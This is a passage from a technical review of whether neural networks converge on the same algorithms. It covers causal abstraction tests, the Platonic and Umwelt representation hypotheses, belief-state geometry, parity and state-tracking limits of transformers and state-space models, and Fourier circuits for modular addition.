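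An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. P is true if the first pair matches, Q is true if the second pair matches, and the answer is yes if P equals Q. On "AB CC", P is false and Q is true, so the answer is no. Forcing P to be true changes the answer to yes.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers use activation patching on the part that supposedly holds P. If they patch it from a run on "AA CD", whose first pair matches, into a run on "AB CC", the algorithm predicts that the output will change to yes. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. Formally, with L for the network and H for the algorithm, the requirement is

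τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

where Lᵢ is the network under intervention i, τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. Running the altered network and then translating must give the same result as running the correspondingly altered algorithm.

In a small network that Geiger and colleagues present, two hidden units together represent P. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero, so the units are equal exactly when the first two inputs match. Variables are rarely this easy to locate in trained networks. In earlier experiments on this task, Geiger and other colleagues could not find sets of neurons that played the roles of P and Q, but after they rotated a hidden layer, sets of the new coordinates did. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which uses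 gradient descent to adjust the rotation until swapping values in the new coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

Some changes of coordinates are harmful, though. Suppose two coordinates hold the bits P and Q, and someone recodes them as (P XOR Q, Q). The recoding loses no information, but setting P to 0 now requires copying the current value of Q into the first coordinate, so a researcher can no longer set P by fixing a single coordinate. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, use an example of this kind and prove a general result about networks in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. Reversible changes within blocks, followed by a reordering of compatible coordinates, preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks, provided that researchers keep track of which coordinates belong to which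 concept. Any other recoding breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others. Matching whole blocks is therefore safer than matching the coordinates inside them when comparing networks.

### When several algorithms pass

A causal test is most useful if only one algorithm can pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was the case in networks small enough to search through the possible explanations. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then tried to align two candidate algorithms with it. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 perfect mappings of one or the other onto the network's units.

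They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits and then interpreting them. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of about 536 consistent ways. Most of the resulting explanations were incompatible with one another, and preferring the simplest did not narrow them down to one. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the improvement levelled off after four gates.

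Distributed alignment search normally uses only rotations or similar linear maps to translate between network and algorithm, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main one is that each hidden layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs. A sufficiently complicated map can then rearrange that information to fit whatever variables the algorithm has.

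Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models with random, untrained weights. With linear maps, the fit was close to perfect only after full training.

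### Replies to the identifiability objection

One response Méloux and colleagues offer is to accept that a network can have many explanations and judge each by how well it helps people predict and control the network. They also suggest checking explanations against several kinds of evidence and adopting stricter causal criteria, including a requirement to justify whatever an explanation leaves out. Their networks were tiny, so the ambiguity may be less severe in language models, but they think anyone who expects this should have to show why.

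Allowing only linear maps would avoid the trivial matches in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, but they know of no principled reason to assume that networks always encode information linearly, and Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that do not. The restriction also would not remove the ambiguity in the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues found it by working directly with the units, without elaborate recoding.

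Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that causal abstraction is still useful. They treat it as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, and expect a good explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs as well. If a child really solves the pairs task by computing P and Q, the same algorithm should predict the child's answers when the objects are arrows instead of faces. An alignment contrived to fit known inputs may not predict answers on new ones. Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply, because their nonlinear map had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. New inputs can also distinguish algorithms that agree on the old ones, as the inputs 0.4 and 0.4 did for the two XOR networks.

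If each of two networks fits several algorithms, finding one that fits both is weak evidence that they work alike. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore compare whole sets of implementations. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. The pair scores close to 1 if a network resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other network, and 0 if it always resembles its own variants more.

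One test of the method used transformers that judge whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It covered six hand-coded algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves but only 0.01 against the counting ones, so the score also reflected broad similarities. The method has the advantage of needing no description of the algorithm, but it relies on linear maps, so it could miss a shared algorithm that two networks encode in very different ways.

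Equivalence in this sense also depends on how much detail the interpretation includes. All networks that solve the task are equivalent if it specifies only the outputs, but almost none are if it specifies every internal value. Sun and Toneva conclude that a useful notion of equivalence must be relative to a chosen level of abstraction.

A claim that a mechanism generalises must therefore say which level it concerns. "Induction heads are universal" could mean that all language models have heads with this function, or that the heads also depend on the same other components and encode information in the same way. If a transformer and a convolutional network learn "similar values" from the same training, they may have similar shards, or they may only make similar choices. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that interpretability papers making causal claims should state the assumptions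 under which an experiment picks out one mechanism. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section stating these assumptions.

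## Theoretical reasons to expect similar or different algorithms

Theoretical arguments for convergence mostly concern representations, meaning which information networks hold and which inputs they represent as similar. The arguments for divergence are about computation. Some architectures can run algorithms that others can't, so two networks may hold the same information but compute it by different methods.

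### Arguments for shared representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure.

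Huh and colleagues describe a representation by the similarities it creates between inputs. If a network turns inputs x and y into vectors f(x) and f(y), the inner product f(x)·f(y) measures how similar the network makes them. Two representations agree if, for example, both place dogs closer to wolves than to lorries. Rotating all the vectors leaves every inner product unchanged.

In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations will work for a network that must do many tasks, because each added task rules some out. A network that only separates dogs from cats could rely on ear shape, but one that must also name breeds and describe scenes has to represent much more. The argument applies to networks that share a wide range of tasks, and Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for driving cars may have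 little in common. Even when networks do share many tasks, the smaller set of solutions may still contain very different ones.

One argument for expecting similar representations is based on capacity. If one representation is best for a training objective, small networks with different designs may be unable to learn it and may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can learn it and so should agree. The weak point of this argument is that it assumes a single best representation. If several are equally good, larger networks could learn any of them and may still differ.

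Huh and colleagues' third argument for convergence is based on simplicity. A huge network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple fits, and they expect this bias to strengthen with size. But networks will converge for this reason only if the same solutions are simple for all of them. A procedure that a recurrent network carries out by repeating one small step may require many layers in a transformer.

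Huh and colleagues also worked out where convergence would end in an idealised world. This world consists of discrete events, and every observation, whether an image or a sentence, corresponds to exactly one event. They considered contrastive learners, which learn to distinguish observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the inner products in such a network equal, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information:

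PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes, and they appear together in 5%. If they were independent, they would appear together in only 1%, so their PMI is log 5. A network trained on images and another trained on sentences would both learn this value, because in the idealised world their training data record the same events under different labels.

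The proof no longer holds if observations lose information. In the paper's example, a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two kinds of data share then limits how similar the representations can become. The similarity they measured between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This objection is weaker against the PMI result, which specifies a particular set of similarities, but that result covers only contrastive learners in an idealised world.

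None of these arguments is about the steps a network uses to compute its vectors. The Platonic hypothesis could therefore be true even if weak universality, the claim that networks converge on the same algorithms, were false.

### What optimal prediction requires

A more precise argument for convergence starts from the structure of the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied text generated by hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Its three hidden states can be called Zero, One and Random, after the token that comes next.

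An observer who sees only the tokens has to infer the current state. The observer's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. If η is the current belief and the next token is x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

The matrix T(x) contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, **1** is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Starting with no information, the observer's beliefs develop like this:

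| Tokens seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if a 0 follows, the token after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. To predict that later token well, a network must keep more information than its next-token prediction contains, even though the training objective appears to require only that prediction.

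Three probabilities that sum to 1 define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The arrangement of all possible beliefs in this triangle is called the belief-state geometry. The example above has only a few points, but another three-state process, Mess3, has infinitely many, which form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to look for the triangle in its 64-dimensional residual stream. They found a two-dimensional projection that closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the centre, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting many dimensions.

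They also trained a transformer on a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

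The theoretical case is strongest for recurrent networks. A recurrent network's hidden state is its only record of the past, so in an optimal network it must contain everything about the past that helps predict the future. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that this is much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. The theory also doesn't require a network to store beliefs in a form that linear regression can recover. Someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the 36-state process perfectly without storing beliefs that way.

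In practice, trained networks with different architectures often do store beliefs in this form. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested transformers, LSTMs, plain recurrent networks and GRUs, another gated recurrent design, on Mess3 and two processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. One of these two processes has a compact description in the mathematics of a single quantum bit, and the other needs a more general formalism. Neither the networks nor the data involve quantum physics. In transformers and LSTMs, similarities between beliefs matched the theory with R² between 0.99 and 1.00. Networks with random weights matched it poorly.

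The researchers fitted a separate linear map for each network, so these results show only that each network contains a copy of the same geometry. The rest of the networks' activations may differ.

Large language models can also form this geometry without training on the process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered the belief geometry from the activations of Qwen3.5-9B, an off-the-shelf model, when its prompt contained only tokens from a hidden Markov model. For every process except Mess3, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did.

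### The same beliefs by different routes

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformers had a circuit for updating beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for one in single-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Bayes' rule is recursive, since each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention, however, processes all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. The team found that it computes an approximation:

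approximate belief = π + Σ [P(current state | token s) − π]

Here π is the belief before any tokens arrive. Each term in the sum is the correction that one token would justify if it were the only evidence. Because the sum ignores how tokens interact, the activations after attention form a fractal that differs from the true one. The MLP then warps it into approximately the correct geometry.

This account predicts how attention decays with distance. In Mess3, the process moves to each of the other two hidden states with probability x at every step, so a token's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step back. With x = 0.15, the influence falls to 55% after one step and about 17% after three, and the measured attention weights closely followed this pattern.

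If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so evidence for a state at one step counts against that state at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted less well, while those with two heads used one for positive contributions and the other for negative ones. A recurrent network could avoid the need for a second head by updating its belief state at each token. Optimal prediction therefore constrains what a network must compute, while the architecture influences how it does so.

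*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports a similar difference between transformers and Mamba, a state-space model. Both arranged their representations of beliefs around the corners of the same geometric figure, but the transformers did this by matching tokens through attention, and Mamba by selectively updating its state. LSTMs failed to carry beliefs forward under the paper's training protocol, so an architecture that represents beliefs in one experiment may not do so in another.

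### Parity: one step at a time or all at once

Parity is a simpler case in which the algorithms differ. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A recurrent network can compute it by storing a single bit, starting at 0, and flipping it each time it reads a 1. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the stored bit becomes 1, stays at 1, returns to 0 and ends at 1, which is the string's parity.

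A transformer can instead attend equally to all four positions, which gives an average of 3/4. Combined with the string's length, this gives a count of 3, which an MLP can then classify as odd.

It could also treat the string as the instructions "flip, keep, flip, flip" and combine them in pairs. The first pair amounts to a flip and the second to no change, so the whole string amounts to a flip. All three methods give the right answer, but only the counting method produces the number 3 along the way.

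Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied parity as one example of an automaton, a machine that has a finite set of states and updates its state at each input. They call a network a shortcut if it reproduces the automaton's states with far fewer layers than there are inputs. They proved that transformers can do this for every finite automaton by combining the state updates in pairs. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so a string of 100 inputs takes seven rounds of pairing.

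In one experiment, transformers with up to 16 layers learned to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. With so few layers, the networks could not have made 100 updates one after another, so they must have found shortcuts of some kind.

Transformers' errors on parity suggest that they were counting the ones. More than 95% of random 100-bit strings contain between 40 and 60 ones, so a network that counts gets little or no training on whether 90 is odd or even. A network that flips a stored bit doesn't need this, because it only has to handle four combinations of stored bit and next input. Transformers became less accurate as the number of ones moved away from the counts common in training, and also on longer strings, while LSTMs remained perfectly accurate.

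This evidence is mostly behavioural, since Liu and colleagues did not fully trace the mechanisms. But it resembles the bracket experiments, where many single-layer transformers relied on bracket counts, while LSTMs tended to follow the order-dependent rule.

Liu and colleagues found that architecture alone did not determine which algorithm a transformer learned. When they trained transformers to write out intermediate states and gave them a bias towards recent tokens, the transformers learned the step-by-step solution, and their accuracy stayed perfect on unusual and longer strings. A transformer that writes out its reasoning may therefore use a different algorithm than it would when answering at once.

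### Limits on what an architecture can compute

Transformers and recurrent networks can both compute parity, so on that task they differ only in what they tend to learn. For some other tasks, no known fixed-depth method can replace the step-by-step one. Suppose five balls sit in a row and a text lists a long series of swaps. A recurrent network can work out where each ball ends up by keeping track of the current arrangement and updating it after every swap.

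Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, analysed such tasks using complexity theory. Earlier work had shown that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, meaning those solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Merrill and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to Mamba and to S4, an earlier state-space model.

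Tracking the balls is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, and most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer, S4 model or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can track the balls through arbitrarily long lists of swaps, although a single-layer recurrent network can.

The result for Mamba is surprising because its design looks recurrent. Leaving out some details, a state-space layer computes

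h(i) = A(i) h(i−1) + B(i) x(i)

where h is the state and x the input. In Mamba, however, A(i) only rescales each entry of the state separately. The order of rescalings doesn't matter, but the order of swaps does: swapping the balls in positions 1 and 2 and then those in 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from doing the reverse. And since no nonlinear function comes between the steps, the layer's whole calculation unrolls into a sum that a shallow circuit can compute.

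Merrill and colleagues tested the theory on a closely related task. Recurrent networks learned it with one layer however long the sequence, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. When the researchers changed S4 so that each input selected a full matrix for A(i), one layer was enough. For tracking states, standard Mamba has more in common with transformers than with classic recurrent networks. Predictions about which networks will share an algorithm should therefore depend on details such as the form of A(i), not just on whether a design is called recurrent.

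These theorems apply directly to algorithms, unlike the arguments for shared representations. If the conjecture about NC¹ is true, a fixed-depth transformer cannot contain the recurrent network's general method for tracking swaps. But the theorems concern worst cases and sequences of unlimited length. A deep enough transformer can handle all sequences up to a given length, and ordinary text may rarely require such careful tracking. The theorems also don't show which possible algorithm training will find. Merrill and colleagues' transformers and state-space models needed extra layers even for an easier task inside TC⁰, perhaps because a fixed-depth solution exists but is hard to learn.

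### Universal phenomena or overlapping constraints

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a physics-like theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. One of their five lines of evidence is that the same phenomena increasingly appear across settings, including similar representations and similar preferences for some solutions over others. They predict that a common theory will account for coarse statistics, such as how performance improves with scale.

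Two networks can follow the same scaling law while learning very different algorithms, such as counting ones and flipping a bit. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, which leaves the study of particular mechanisms largely to interpretability.

They also note that universal phenomena have become more common as developers have settled on the same best practices, so some of the similarity may come from similar engineering. Huh and colleagues raise a related concern, that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may have pushed models towards similar designs.

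Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, attribute shared representations to overlap between the constraints on different systems, and reject the idea that capable systems are all approaching one best representation. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't. For a neural network, the corresponding constraints include its architecture, training data and objective.

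The Platonic hypothesis holds that there is one best representation, so differences between networks should shrink as the networks improve, and any that remain should look like noise. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that some differences will persist and will follow differences in the constraints. As evidence, Bosch and colleagues point out that most conventionally trained image networks rely more on texture and less on overall shape than people do.

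These predictions concern representations, but the reasoning extends to algorithms. The parity results fit it well, since the transformers and LSTMs differed systematically, in a way that reflected their designs. The reasoning conflicts with the claim by some shard theorists that an agent's values depend little on its architecture, at least if those values depend on how the agent represents the world.

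The Umwelt hypothesis is hard to refute, however, unless researchers specify in advance which constraints matter. Otherwise they can attribute any similarity to constraints that overlap and any difference to constraints that don't. Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks with different random starting weights. But such networks can have the same architecture, data and objective, and therefore the same Umwelt, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect them to differ. Path dependence explains those differences better.

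## Experiments with small networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition wraps round after a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Modular addition has become the standard task for comparing learned algorithms because researchers can work out almost everything small networks do to solve it, and can train hundreds of them with different architectures and seeds.

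With a modulus of 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. They also know in advance what a compact solution could look like. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a set of shared waves can express the whole addition table, so a network doesn't have to store each answer separately. A network need not use this structure, but researchers can check whether different networks do.

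### The Fourier solution

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition problems modulo 113. The network soon solved its training problems, but it got most of the others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The team then reverse-engineered the trained network.

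The network places every number on a circle. At frequency k, the number x sits at the angle wx, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

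These identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information it moves by a weight that also depends on the input. Two of the network's four heads worked this way, and the other two mainly amplified the embeddings, the vectors that initially represent the numbers.

The output weights then compare the result with every possible answer c:

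cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For any particular c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step needs only a weighted sum. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds the results. If every frequency has equal weight, the score for answer c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), summed over the frequencies k

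Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The ordinary sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. The scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores highest, at 1, but the next-highest answers score 0.62. Adding the other frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another.

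With a larger modulus, a single frequency can leave a smaller gap between the scores of the correct answer and the closest wrong one. At frequency 14 with modulus 113, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so combining the two frequencies rules it out. Modulus 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, and the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

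Five cosine terms, one for each of these frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five from the outputs raised the loss substantially. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

### How widely the solution recurs

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more seeds. These networks used the same algorithm but different sets of three or four frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31. The team also varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers. Every network that generalised after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, used some version of the algorithm.

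When the modulus is prime, changing the frequency reorders the numbers round the circle but leaves the calculation otherwise the same. With modulus 7, for example, frequency 1 arranges the numbers in their usual order, while frequency 2 arranges them as 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant can turn any frequency into any other, so the task itself gives no reason to prefer one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice in two-layer perceptrons to their random starting weights.

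Fourier solutions also appear under different kinds of training. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) used image generators that received pictures of two numbers and had to produce a picture of their sum. These models also computed the products of sines and cosines that the trigonometric identities require. *Assign and Add* (2026) found a known Fourier circuit in a model trained on a larger arithmetic task that included modular addition as one component.

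*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) varied the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Networks trained with different rules agreed about as closely as networks that differed only in seed. The part of the outputs that the Fourier formula did not explain had a correlation of only 0.235 between networks with different starting weights, so there was little sign that the networks shared a second algorithm.

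In most small networks trained on modular addition, each unit in the MLP responds mainly to one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that gradient descent on this task does not by itself guarantee this, because training a network with a single hidden unit can produce a unit that does not respond mainly to one frequency. That network is too small to be typical, however.

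### From addition to shuffles

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining the elements of a set in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Combining shuffles of five cards is another, since one shuffle followed by another amounts to a single shuffle. Unlike in addition, the result can depend on the order in which the shuffles are done.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one algorithm for all such tasks. Mathematicians can represent a group's elements as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of a, the proposed algorithm computes ρ(a)ρ(b) and scores each answer c by

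score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is right, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier solution is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But several sets of matrices would work for a given group, and networks differed in which sets they learned and how many. Among 50 MLPs trained on permutations of five items, most learned two sets and some learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer sets than MLPs, even though the transformers had more parameters. The team took these results as evidence for weak universality and against the strong version.

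In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiments on shuffles of five and six cards and found a different algorithm. In their account, groups of units detect where individual cards go. Suppose a unit detects whether card 5 ends up in place 1 after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves card 5 to some place, and the second moves whatever is in a particular place to place 1. Card 5 ends up in place 1 only if those two places are the same.

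The unit checks this by adding two numbers:

| Place | If the first shuffle moves card 5 here | If the second shuffle moves this place to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the places match, the numbers cancel and the unit does not fire; otherwise, the sum is positive or negative. The unit fires only when the sum is positive, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to catch the negative sums. When either unit fires, it rules out one destination for one card, and with enough of these units the network can identify the whole shuffle.

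The two accounts are hard to tell apart partly because they predict similar measurements. A unit that depends only on where one card goes also looks simple when researchers decompose its activity into the matrix representations that Chughtai and colleagues used. Their ablations showed that those components mattered, but not that the network multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues had the same architecture and the earlier paper to work from, but still needed extensive effort to understand why the interpretations differed. Their result weakens the case for a single algorithm across all groups, but doesn't weaken the evidence on modular addition.

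### Clocks and pizzas

For modular addition, the main challenge to universality came from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared ordinary one-layer transformers with versions whose attention was uniform, meaning that both inputs received the same fixed weight. Uniform attention can add the two embeddings but cannot multiply them, yet the networks that used it still solved the task.

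Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm that Nanda's team had found the clock, because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. They called the alternative the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

This midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a+b, so the network has to determine which slice of the pizza the point is in. It does this by combining absolute values. For example, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which doubles the half-angle in the formula. MLP units that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values, using one unit for the positive part and another for the negative part.

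The resulting score for answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are. In the earlier example, with p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, the first factor is 0.62, so the correct answer scores 0.62 instead of the clock's 1. For the inputs 0 and 3, which are almost opposite each other on the circle, the factor is 0.22. Their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet, so the network can easily confuse one slice with another.

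This gave the researchers ways to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance is close to 1 if the correct answer's score barely depends on a−b and close to 0 if it depends on little else. A typical ordinary transformer scored 0.85 and one with uniform attention scored 0.17. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in the two input embeddings. It was 99% with uniform attention and 33% with ordinary attention. When the researchers kept only one circle in the uniform-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

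They then mixed uniform and learned attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. However, after several attempts, the team obtained a pizza from a wide transformer even with ordinary attention.

Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what algorithms they used. Later debate has mostly concerned the networks with circular embeddings.

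### A common structure

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They studied MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first MLP layer, they found that the input to each unit, before the nonlinearity, was well approximated by

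cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

Here n is the modulus and f is the unit's frequency. The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b the unit responds to most strongly.

They compare the whole network to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus has no factors to divide by in this way, but units at different frequencies can still narrow down the answer. In a simplified example with modulus 7, a unit at frequency 1 might respond when the answer is 0, 1 or 2, which are neighbours on its circle. At frequency 2, the neighbours of 1 are 4 and 5, so another unit might respond when the answer is 4, 1 or 5. If both units respond, the answer must be 1.

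Few frequencies are necessary. McCracken and colleagues model the output as a sum of m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. They prove that, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other answer by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. The required number grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The number of frequencies in the trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs also grew roughly logarithmically.

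### The manifolds of modular addition

In December 2025, an overlapping team tested the clock and pizza distinction directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared four architectures with modulus 59. All of them learned a 128-dimensional embedding for each number, but they passed the embeddings to the MLP in different ways:

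| Architecture | What the MLP receives | Typical shape in its first layer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | The sum of the two embeddings | Disc |
| MLP-Concat | The two embeddings side by side | Torus |
| Attention 0.0 | Embeddings combined by uniform attention | Disc |
| Attention 1.0 | Embeddings combined by learned attention | Disc |

The shapes come from treating all units with the same frequency as one group. Each pair of inputs produces one value per unit in the group, and these values are the coordinates of a point. The points for all 3,481 pairs form the shape, which is called a manifold if it is smooth.

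The paper's main theorem gives these shapes in closed form. Let θa = 2πfa/n and θb = 2πfb/n. If each unit has the same phase φ for both inputs, its value before the nonlinearity is

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ) = (cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ

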